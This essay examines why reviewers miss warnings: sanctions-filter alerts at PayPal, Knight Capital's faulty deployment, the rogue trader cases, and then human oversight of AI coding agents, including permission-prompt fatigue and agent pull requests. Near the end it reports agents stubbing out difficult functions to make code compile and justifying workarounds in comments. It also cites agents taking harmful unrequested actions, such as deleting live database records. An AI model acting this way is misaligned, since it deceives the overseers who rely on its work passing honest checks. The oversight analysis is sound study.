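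Payment companies use filters to find customers who are on government sanctions lists. In January 2009 the US State Department put a PayPal customer on such a list for supporting the spread of weapons of mass destruction. PayPal's filter malfunctioned and missed him for about six months. It then flagged his account seven times before anyone blocked it, according to *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015* (2015) from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

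OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with PayPal explains why the reviewers dismissed the alerts. The first reviewer mistakenly believed that the alert only required confirming the customer's name and address. Over the next few months the filter raised four more alerts, and a different employee handled each. All four employees dismissed them because colleagues had dismissed the earlier ones, which made the new alerts look like duplicates.

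The sixth alert came in February 2013. This time the reviewer followed the procedure by restricting the account and asking for documents. The customer sent a passport whose date and place of birth matched the sanctions list exactly. The reviewer lifted the hold anyway, apparently without understanding why the filter had flagged the account. PayPal blocked the account after the seventh alert, in April 2013.

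By then PayPal had processed 136 payments for this customer, worth $7,091.77 in total. OFAC started the penalty for these payments at $17 million because it judged that PayPal had shown reckless disregard for the rules. PayPal settled this and several hundred other apparent violations for about $7.7 million. The payments averaged $52, so a reviewer may have seen little at stake, but the harm from releasing an item can far exceed its dollar value.

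### A launch date at Knight Capital

In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 3 July the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, approved a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, which planned to launch it on 1 August. Knight wrote new software so its customers could take part, and on 27 July it began installing the software in stages on eight servers.

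According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. No second technician reviewed the installation, so nobody noticed that the eighth server lacked the new code.

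Knight also received a warning on the morning of the launch. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to an automatic stop. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those too.

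The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the loss. It does not say that anyone skipped a review to meet the deadline, although the programme launched less than a month after its approval, which suggests a rush. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but no written rule required a review for this system, so the technicians might have left out the second check even with a month to spare.

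### Why the shortcut wins

Waiting causes immediate problems, usually for someone who is easy to identify. A patient is anxious, a scanner stands idle, or a supplier is on the phone asking for £18,400. The harm from releasing a bad item is uncertain, comes later if at all, and may fall on someone else. If 1% of an agent's payments are bad and the company never recovers the money, releasing one £18,400 payment unchecked costs the company £184 on average. That may well be more than an hour's delay would cost, but the company bears that loss, while the clerk has to deal with the supplier's call.

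Experience then seems to show that the shortcut is safe. If a clerk releases 50 payments unchecked, there is a 61% chance that none of them is bad. If the agent improves and only one payment in a thousand is bad, the chance rises to 95%. The clerk also learns nothing from a bad payment that nobody discovers.

The way a system presents the choice can add to the imbalance. At Citigroup, "Cancel all" would have thrown away an order that the trader believed was correct, and the window had no option to hold the order for review. A permission prompt also interrupts the person who wants the work done, and some users of coding agents switch to automatic approval in response.

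Many overrides are nevertheless right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of prescribing alerts, found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and that 29% to 100% of those overrides were judged appropriate. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show that people are ignoring good warnings.

An emergency route becomes routine when people can use it freely and nobody asks afterwards whether there was an emergency. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic was causing wide price swings, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. On the day of the $444 billion order, the control suspended only eight of the orders, and both regulators concluded that a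 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days, on 5 May according to the Prudential Regulation Authority and on 6 May according to the FCA.

If the Vanderbilt nurse's account is right, the hospital's overrides followed the same course. The records upgrade created a delay, nurses used the override to avoid it, and they came to rely on the override for ordinary supplies such as bags of fluid. By then, removing the override would have brought back the delay for every patient, while keeping it caused no visible harm until a nurse withdrew the wrong drug.

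Time pressure is well documented in only some of these cases. Inspectors recorded it in Vanderbilt's scanning department, and surveys of nurses recorded queues at cabinets. The FCA found that Citigroup's monitoring team was short of staff, but neither regulator says that the trader was in a hurry. Some urgency is plausible there and at Knight, because prices move while a trader hesitates. OFAC mentions no time pressure at PayPal, where the sixth reviewer took the time to ask for a passport and still cleared the customer. More staff might have helped Citigroup's monitors, but the PayPal reviewer needed to know what the filter had found.

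## What do the rogue trader cases show about checks that were carried out?

In the rogue trader cases, bank staff saw signs of the fraud, asked the trader about them and closed the matter after getting an answer, usually in line with the bank's procedures. These cases differ from an overridden hold or a skipped check, where no review takes place.

A bank's front office makes trades, and its back office confirms and settles them and enters them in the accounts. The middle office helps traders keep their records and runs the first checks on their positions and profits. Most of these checks are detective controls, and a trader's losses can grow quickly before anyone discovers them. Weston (2007), in *Corporate Governance And Fraud*, agrees with earlier research that "doubling", or raising the stake after a loss to win the money back, was a key feature of the losses at Barings and National Australia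 Bank.

The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost US$1.3 billion, according to Ansley in the *New Zealand Herald*. Leeson also ran the office that settled his trades, so he was both maker and checker. The case is a good argument for separating the two roles, but it can't show how well a separate checker works. Société Générale and UBS both had many separate checkers.

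### 74 alerts at Société Générale

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader on a desk with a risk limit of €125 million, had built up a €49 billion bet on share indices. He had hidden this and earlier bets behind false entries in the bank's systems. Closing the position cost €6.4 billion. His earlier bets had made €1.5 billion in 2007, so the bank put its overall loss at €4.9 billion.

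*Mission Green* (2008), the final report by Société Générale's own inspectors, concludes that staff had on the whole carried out the controls as the procedures required. Among the controls that could have revealed the fraud, the inspectors found only three cases in which staff had not followed procedure.

The inspectors' final list has 74 missed warnings, dating from June 2006 to January 2008. Press accounts put the number at 75 or 93. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), published three months before the final list, contains a provisional list that adds up to 75, but 93 matches neither list. The inspectors counted as an alert any email exchange that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly in this trader's transactions, so "alert" here usually means a question from a colleague, whereas elsewhere it means an automatic flag.

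They found a direct link to the fraud in 39 of the alerts, an indirect link in 25 and no established link in 10.

| Control | Alerts | Directly linked | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | 2 | Told the trader and his managers, then made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Front-office results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Asked the trader, did not verify his answers |
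| Front-office records against back-office records | 10 | 9 | Asked the trader, did not verify his answers |
| Changes in account balances | 7 | 0 | Confirmed that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of new trades | 6 | 3 | Asked the trader, did not verify his answers |
| Accounts of companies within the group | 5 | 5 | Accepted an explanation from the operations division |
| Exposure to other firms | 2 | 2 | Passed the alert on to staff who did not try to understand the trader's answer |
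| Capital the bank must hold | 1 | 1 | Kept asking, which exposed the fraud |
| Other checks | 5 | 5 | Settled the discrepancy without proof, or checked only that the invoices matched |

Apart from the capital check, 38 directly linked alerts failed to expose the fraud. If each had had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing it, the chance of all 38 failing would have been under 2%. Either the chance was much smaller each time, or the follow-ups tended to fail for the same reason. The inspectors describe staff in different departments relying on what the trader told them, which suggests a shared reason.

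Checkers sometimes relied on the trader's own explanation without knowing it. In July 2007, a member of the middle office asked Kerviel's assistant about a discrepancy. The assistant asked Kerviel and repeated his answer unchanged. Because the assistant worked for the operations division, which was independent of the front office, the answer seemed independent too. The inspectors suspected that the assistant had colluded with Kerviel, but they could not question the assistant and left the matter to the courts. Even if the assistant had acted in good faith, the answer would have been worthless as a check because it came from Kerviel.

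The bank's board also hired the audit firm PwC to review the weaknesses in its controls, using the inspectors' findings. According to PwC (2008), staff had confused the task of reporting and clearing discrepancies with the task of validating the explanations and corrections that people offered for them.

In June 2007, for example, accountants found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the earnings that two companies in the group had recorded on trades with each other. They asked the operations division for an explanation, as the procedure required. They were told that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty (the other party to a trade), and they did not report the amounts to their superiors. Correcting an entry makes the two sets of records agree, but it doesn't show whether the trade ever existed.

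Staff seldom went beyond their instructions. The inspectors note that staff did not usually tell their superiors about an anomaly, even a very large one, unless the procedure required it. But in April and May 2007 the middle office did tell two managers above the trader's desk about anomalies that he had not explained coherently. Neither reacted, so escalation alone would not have been enough.

### Twice the volume and no manager

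The trader's unit doubled its volume of transactions in twelve months, and its front office grew from 4 people to 23 in two years. The middle office was chronically understaffed in 2007 after many people left. PwC says that the resources for checking front-office activity did not match the amount of activity, and that the middle and back offices also lacked senior staff. Staff had so much work, and so much of it was manual, that some of the controls did not work effectively.

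This seems to contradict the inspectors, who found that staff rarely departed from the procedures. Both findings can be right if staff completed each required step but had neither the time nor the experience to look further. Neither report estimates how long staff spent on each discrepancy or how many discrepancies were waiting, so we can't tell how much faster they worked as volume rose.

The lack of a manager is easier to connect to the fraud. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody supervised the desk at that level from 12 January to 1 April. During those weeks Kerviel's hidden position grew to about €5.5 billion. The desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly earnings without really checking them. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading account, so for that month's figures Société Générale had the same arrangement as Barings.

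The new manager had never supervised traders and looked at neither the daily list of trades nor the tool that explained profits and losses. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that consulting these would have exposed the fraud. The manager satisfactorily checked that the desk's net risk stayed within its limit, but the false entries made that risk look small. He told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer the control staff's questions, and the control staff were also relying on the trader's answers.

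The unit's head knew the new manager was inexperienced but gave him little help. In the second half of 2007, both men were busy with the unit's rapid growth, staff turnover and trades that the American mortgage crisis had put at risk. They also thought Kerviel's kind of trading carried the least operational risk. Growth therefore weakened supervision as well as the middle office.

Société Générale had several reasons to look at Kerviel. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times as much as the year before and 59% of his desk's total. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from trading with the bank's own money, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that to legitimate trades. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank twice about his trading. One question concerned the purchase of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in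 two hours. The compliance department sent Kerviel's explanations to his manager for verification, and the manager did not react.

### The alert that staff kept asking about

The fraud came to light through eight false trades. On 7 January 2008 the risk department's daily report showed an exposure to one counterparty so large that staff suspected an error. A member of the front-office support team asked Kerviel for an explanation and later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood his answer. On 9 January he said he had cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared from the next day's report, and the risk department considered the problem closed.

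Meanwhile, accountants were calculating how much capital the bank needed to hold, using data from 8 January that still included the eight trades. On 15 January their result came out far too high. They learned that the trades had been cancelled, but they still had to decide how to count them in the year-end figures. One of them did not understand Kerviel's explanation and took the problem to a manager.

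The next day, the middle office assured the accountants that it had received confirmations for the trades and validated them, but the confirmations were forged. One accountant had emailed the operations division to ask it to investigate the amounts, and later called the email "an excess of zealousness" because the middle office had already done the verification. Another, who had a heavy workload, handed the problem to his manager. Several people questioned Kerviel by phone, by email and in a meeting, but could not follow his answers.

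On 18 January the problem reached front-office managers. At a meeting that evening, somebody suggested phoning the supposed counterparty on Saturday. The bank learned from the call that the trade did not exist, and by Sunday it had found the €49 billion position.

The accountants asked about the same eight trades that the risk department had dealt with a week earlier. Cancelling the trades had removed the risk department's alert but did not answer the accountants' question. The accountants treated the problem as unsolved when they did not understand an explanation. Even so, the fraud went undiscovered through four more days of questions, until somebody asked a person outside the bank.

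The early closure was probably costly. Kerviel built the €49 billion position between 2 and 18 January, so a phone call on 8 January would most likely have revealed a much smaller position.

### UBS and the desk that always had discrepancies

UBS, a Swiss bank, lost $2.3 billion in 2011 through unauthorised trading by Kweku Adoboli, a trader on a small London desk. A court convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The Financial Services Authority, then the British financial regulator, fined the bank £29.7 million. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2012) draws on an independent investigation and mainly covers the last three and a half months of the fraud, though lower levels of unauthorised trading went back to December 2008.

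The operations division compared trading records and followed up discrepancies. The desk had long produced many of these and was known for it. Junior staff appear to have come to expect them, so they neither investigated the new ones nor reported them to their managers. Each mistake therefore seems to have received less checking, although a desk that makes many mistakes needs more.

The operations division also saw its job mainly as helping traders. It worked with them to clear discrepancies quickly, relying on their own explanations, and much of what it told managers was about efficiency. Some middle-office staff hoped to move to the front office, which may have made them reluctant to challenge traders. One false entry appeared on the division's daily list of discrepancies from mid-July until August, when the trader reversed it. A junior employee had accepted his explanation, and the division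 cleared the item without investigating further.

Other staff were responsible for validating the desk's profits. During August the trader asked them to suspend or adjust profits and losses worth $1.6 billion, about 180 times the desk's revenue for the whole of 2010. Adjustments like these have ordinary uses, such as correcting a booking error. A junior controller did not adequately challenge the requests or report them to anyone more senior.

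Supervision of the UBS desk weakened in April 2011, when the bank moved the desk to a new division and replaced its supervisor, who had sat close to the traders, with one in the United States. A computer system produced reports of cancelled, amended and late trades for supervisors to approve. The reports for one group of products kept going to the former supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk. The reports for futures did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders themselves.

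The new supervisor did receive some warnings. The desk exceeded its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. After one breach, he congratulated the desk on the day's profit but reminded it to get permission before exceeding the limit. In August he learned of discrepancies in the desk's futures trades, spoke to the trader and told the operations division that the discrepancies would be gone that day. When more appeared later that month, the trader said he had been too busy to record his trades properly. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not properly investigate.

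Senior staff with more time also missed the fraud. The month-end check for July found a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. It was still open on 11 August, and on 19 August it reached senior managers in the division. The trader was formally required to explain it on 24 August, and a risk committee then concluded that no money was at risk. He cleared the discrepancy on 31 August, and the operations division confirmed this the next day. UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later.

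UBS had already reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading in July 2008, prompted by the losses at Société Générale. The reviewers found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period. But they found that reports of cancelled and amended trades were ineffective, that supervisors lacked useful information and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of the business that included Adoboli's desk. The regulator saw the findings and was satisfied with the bank's plans.

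In December 2010 a second review at UBS concluded that the new reporting system, communication and training had dealt with the weaknesses. It dropped the separate review because a recent internal audit had covered the desk. An audit from June 2010 had found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. The auditors rated this a medium risk, which meant they could close it on documentary evidence without testing the fix. They closed it, much as the bank's junior staff dealt with discrepancies, and within a year the desk's reports were going to the wrong supervisor.

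### The risk figures that nobody believed

Four currency options traders at National Australia Bank (NAB) lost A$360 million, and the losses came to light in January 2004. The traders "routinely breached" their risk limits, according to *Report damns NAB’s internal controls while regulator demands changes*, a trade-press account of the Australian banking regulator's findings. PwC, which investigated for the bank, found that the breaches had gone on for two years and that managers had approved them without taking them seriously. *NAB publishes report on options losses* reports that the risk department did not raise the matter with the chief executive.

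Managers initially had some reason to doubt the figures. *Learning lessons from NAB* reports that for three years the bank had struggled to calculate the desk's value-at-risk, a standard estimate of how much a desk could lose under normal conditions. People in the bank generally considered the results unreliable. After the bank upgraded the system in October 2003, it consistently showed values above the desk's limits, but managers continued to dismiss them.

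Société Générale's risk department had a similar problem. It had raised 25 of the 74 alerts, ten of them in August 2007, and attributed the anomalies to recurring faults in how the computer systems recorded trades. People at all three banks had learned from experience that a source was often wrong. That is a reasonable conclusion after a run of false alarms, and the clinicians and web users described earlier behaved the same way. But someone who stops investigating a source's alarms won't find out whether it has become more accurate. NAB's managers did not change their opinion even after the repair.

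NAB's back office checked that the two sides of an internal deal matched but not that the deal was valid, the same mistake PwC would identify at Société Générale four years later. In October 2003 the back office stopped checking internal deals altogether. *Internal control of derivatives* (Rajwade, 2004) describes both failures. The regulator also found that the bank had no formal policy for handling a breached limit and that nobody was sure who could enforce one (*NAB releases Apra report*). Managers could let breaches pass, so the limits were soft blocks at best.

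### What is an explanation worth?

Most discrepancies in a trading business are honest mistakes, and the person who made the entry is often the only one who can explain it quickly. Asking the trader is a sensible first step, but a dishonest trader will have an answer too.

In signal detection terms, the trader's answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose that one discrepancy in 200 hides a false trade, and that honest traders give a plausible explanation 95% of the time and dishonest ones 90% of the time. After hearing a plausible explanation, the reviewer should lower the probability of a false trade from 0.5% to about 0.47%. The conversation may well feel like a check, but the reviewer has learned almost nothing from it.

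The reviewer learns much more by calling the counterparty. Suppose, for illustration, that counterparties confirm 95% of real trades and 1% of false ones. A failure to confirm then raises the probability that the trade is false from 0.5% to about 9%, and a confirmation lowers it to about one in 20,000. The confirmation would be less reassuring if it could be forged, so the reviewer needs to contact the counterparty directly. Similarly, a clerk who asks an agent why an invoice doesn't match the purchase order may learn where to look, but still has to check the order.

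Asking the same person again adds little. Société Générale's staff questioned Kerviel for more than a year, and each department that accepted his word gave the next one a reason to accept it too. In January 2008, the middle office's validation nearly led the accountants to do the same.

### How much of this did volume cause?

Overload is one of five explanations for these failures, along with deference to profitable traders, weak supervision, missing controls and skilled deceit. The explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to measure how much each contributed.

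Skilled deceit only partly explains why the checks failed to catch Kerviel. He forged seven emails and varied his methods so that he rarely had to deal with the same checkers, and the inspectors count this among the main reasons that he escaped detection. However, one phone call to the right person was enough to expose him. Several of his explanations made no sense to the people who received them, but some reviewers accepted them anyway.

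Managers may plausibly have deferred to the traders, because they had a direct interest in the traders' profits. At NAB, the regulator criticised a front office where "profit is king", and *Leadership, culture and employee deceit*, an analysis of the official reports, concludes that culture and leadership influenced the traders' behaviour. At UBS, the supervisor congratulated the desk the same day it broke its limit. Deference to a star trader is a weaker explanation for Société Générale's control staff, who were already accepting Kerviel's answers in January and February 2007, when his latest annual earnings were only €7 million. They may have deferred to traders in general.

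Société Générale also had no checks on cancelled trades or very large positions, and its inspectors believe such checks would probably have revealed the fraud. But these checks would have led staff to ask the trader more questions, and they were already accepting his answers. UBS had a report on cancelled trades but sent it to the wrong person.

Weak supervision is the best-supported explanation, because the official findings on all three banks cite it and it fits the timing of two of the cases. Kerviel's positions became enormous just after his manager left, and Adoboli's largest losses came within months of his desk's move to a distant supervisor. But attentive managers might not have caught either man early. Kerviel's first manager noticed an unauthorised position of about €10 million in July 2005 and reprimanded him, but did not find the false entries that came with it.

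Volume can explain some of the failure at Société Générale. Growth there stretched the middle office and distracted the managers, and PwC explicitly connects workload with ineffective controls. But most of the documented alerts got a response, and there were fewer than four a month about this trader. The accountant who had too much to do in January 2008 passed the problem to his manager instead of clearing it. Overload probably made staff more likely to do only the minimum, which did not include verifying what the trader told them.

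The evidence for overload is weaker at UBS. The regulator mentions many alerts and discrepancies but does not conclude that the operations division had too few people. The large discrepancy from July stayed open for weeks, and a committee discussed it. Volume did harm there mostly because staff had seen discrepancies for years and had come to expect them. At NAB, the official criticisms concern complacent managers, distrusted figures and missing rules, so volume explains very little of the failure. It explains none of the failure at Barings, because Leeson was acting as the check on himself and more time would not have made him independent.

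Verifying explanations would have taken more staff, though perhaps not many. Kerviel's division at Société Générale had 143 traders. If each had caused 74 alerts over the same 20 months, and an outside confirmation took an hour, checking every explanation would have taken about 10,600 hours, or about four full-time employees. There could have been many more discrepancies, because the inspectors counted only those that led to an email about one trader. But if the bank had hired those four people only to clear discrepancies faster, they would have kept asking Kerviel and accepting his answers.

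## What has happened where people review the work of AI agents?

Most of the evidence on how people review AI agents comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the public API of the AI developer Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Sales, finance and customer service each accounted for a few percent at most. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about permission prompts and pull requests but very little about clerks who approve an agent's payments.

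### Permission prompts

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two figures may describe different people and different requests, because the agent had changed in the meantime and some users had switched to an automated check that replaces most prompts. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful.

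Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered all programs in a language such as Python, and those programs can do almost anything a direct command can.

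People turn approval prompts off more often as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but adds that some users may have been changing a default they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also heavy users, who may have been more willing to automate from the start.

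Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That works for a badly written function, which the user can delete, but not for a command that wipes a folder in half a second, before the user can interrupt it.

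*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 (including a few of the same reports), the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The paper covers only reported cases, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to mishandled files.

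Small surveys suggest that people often click on permission prompts just to get rid of them. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants checked an agent more or less closely depending on the risk of the action, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise developers not to treat a run of approvals as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

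### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe. The figure is consistent with both explanations. If ten requests in a thousand are dangerous, a careful reviewer who refuses nine of them and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.1%. Someone who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%, but lets through ten times as many dangerous requests.

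Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 30 in a thousand, which is more than the careful reviewer does. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they are refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones that don't suit them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they can be critical reviewers when they care about the decision. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the contrast with other requests doesn't prove that they overlook dangerous commands. Testing that would require knowing which requests were bad.

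### Planting a dangerous request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

The result also depended on how many prompts a tester had already seen. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, this seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how often reviewers miss dangerous agent actions as approvals accumulate.

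Real users might do better, because they would be protecting their own computers and code, while the testers had nothing to lose and were being paid to finish a task. They might also do worse, because the planted commands were obvious and people who know they are being watched usually take more care. The result also comes from Anthropic, which published it to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. The 86% miss rate should not be applied to an accounts department, but it makes the one-in-ten miss rate assumed earlier for an unhurried clerk look optimistic.

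In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these, compared with the testers' 14%.

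Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had practised judging examples beforehand. Seven in 18 of Yan's requests were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session. The testers may have missed more because bad requests were so rare, as happens in visual search. If so, users of a reliable agent would catch a smaller share of its bad requests than Yan's figure suggests, because they might see only one in several hundred.

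Yan also found that fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group wrote rules in advance telling the system whether to allow, block or ask about each kind of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people who saw fewer prompts approved more.

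Harmful actions also get past manual approval in real work. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting records from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the share across ordinary use is presumably far lower. Anthropic also did not report how many harmful requests users had refused, so the miss rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

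### Pull requests written by agents

A developer can let an agent run without approval prompts and still have a colleague review the result as a pull request. But removing the prompts may lengthen the queue for review. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted its automated check, those using it produced about 25% more pull requests. The check may not have caused the whole increase, since the customers who adopted it may already have been more productive. If reviewers have no more time than before, some of the extra work will wait for review, just as requests for account closures piled up at TD Bank once its investigators caught up.

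The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by AI agents from 116,211 GitHub projects, according to *Will It Survive?* (2026). Most studies look at a small part of the dataset, usually popular projects where review is routine.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

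| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews mostly contained comments without a decision. The reviewers who became more approving also had the largest drops in comments. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. This time includes the wait in the queue, so the increase doesn't mean that the reviews themselves took longer.

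Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. They found that approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same contrast between agents and humans, but it uses the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

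A competing explanation is that the agents got better. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and a reviewer who sees better code should approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule this out. Their study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that reviewers missed more defects.

Other evidence suggests that oversight was getting stronger. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at pull requests accepted into public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human work. Developers seem to have accepted agents' code unchecked at first, then decided to review it.

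The two findings are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how regular reviewers behaved when they reviewed one. A team can start reviewing every agent pull request and give each one less attention, as queueing arithmetic would predict if the team has no extra reviewers. Yu's data also end in July 2025, about when the decline in unreviewed changes began, so the periods barely overlap.

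For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had given the agent the task. For 21.5% of human pull requests, only the author had examined the change. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Under maker-checker, the agent is the maker and the developer qualifies as a second party, but a developer who misunderstood the task will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding.

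Rejections can be as hard to interpret as approvals. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular projects, of which maintainers had rejected 4,274, or 39%. That rate doesn't necessarily reflect strict review. Studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers had abandoned many of the rejected pull requests. Others were duplicates or failed automatic tests, and most rejected ones had no comment on any line of code. A reviewer with too much to read can clear a queue by rejecting work unread as well as by approving it unread. Rejecting it is safer, but it wastes good work and discourages whoever submitted it.

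Some volunteer projects have tried to reduce the number of submissions they have to review. At the end of January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because worthless reports, many written with AI, were taking up too much of their time. The Zig programming language project bans contributors from using language models. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), by Zig's creator, describes a surge of low-quality contributions that came with the language's indirect connection to Claude. A stranger can use an agent to produce a contribution in minutes, but a volunteer may need an hour to find out that it is useless. A company has more control over how much it has to review because it can tell its own agents to produce less.

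### A million lines in 11 days

Kelley was writing about Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used agents to translate it from the language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate the 535,496 lines. The agents took 11 days, with Sumner supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

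The change added about a million lines, more than any person could have read in that time. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 separate changes, about one every five seconds.

The new code still went through staged release, because it stayed out of the main version until it had passed its checks, almost all of which were automatic. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that it was wrong. They caught some serious faults in code that had compiled without errors, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

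Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, then tested whether the new program behaved as Bun was supposed to. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Sumner's own review focused on the process. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide and tried it on three files. Sumner then read samples of the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents were replacing difficult functions with empty ones to make the code compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround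 that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. A correction like this can fix thousands of lines, but only if the supervisor notices the pattern.

Kelley objects that the same tests had failed to catch many bugs in the old version, so passing them can't justify shipping a million lines that nobody has read. This is a fair point about the tests, since Sumner's post lists more than a dozen crashes and memory faults that the team had recently fixed. Rust's compiler was another safeguard. It rejects many memory errors that Zig allows, except in sections marked "unsafe", and the translation contained such sections. Agents also reviewed the code, but they may have missed the same errors as the agents that wrote it, since all of them were Claude.

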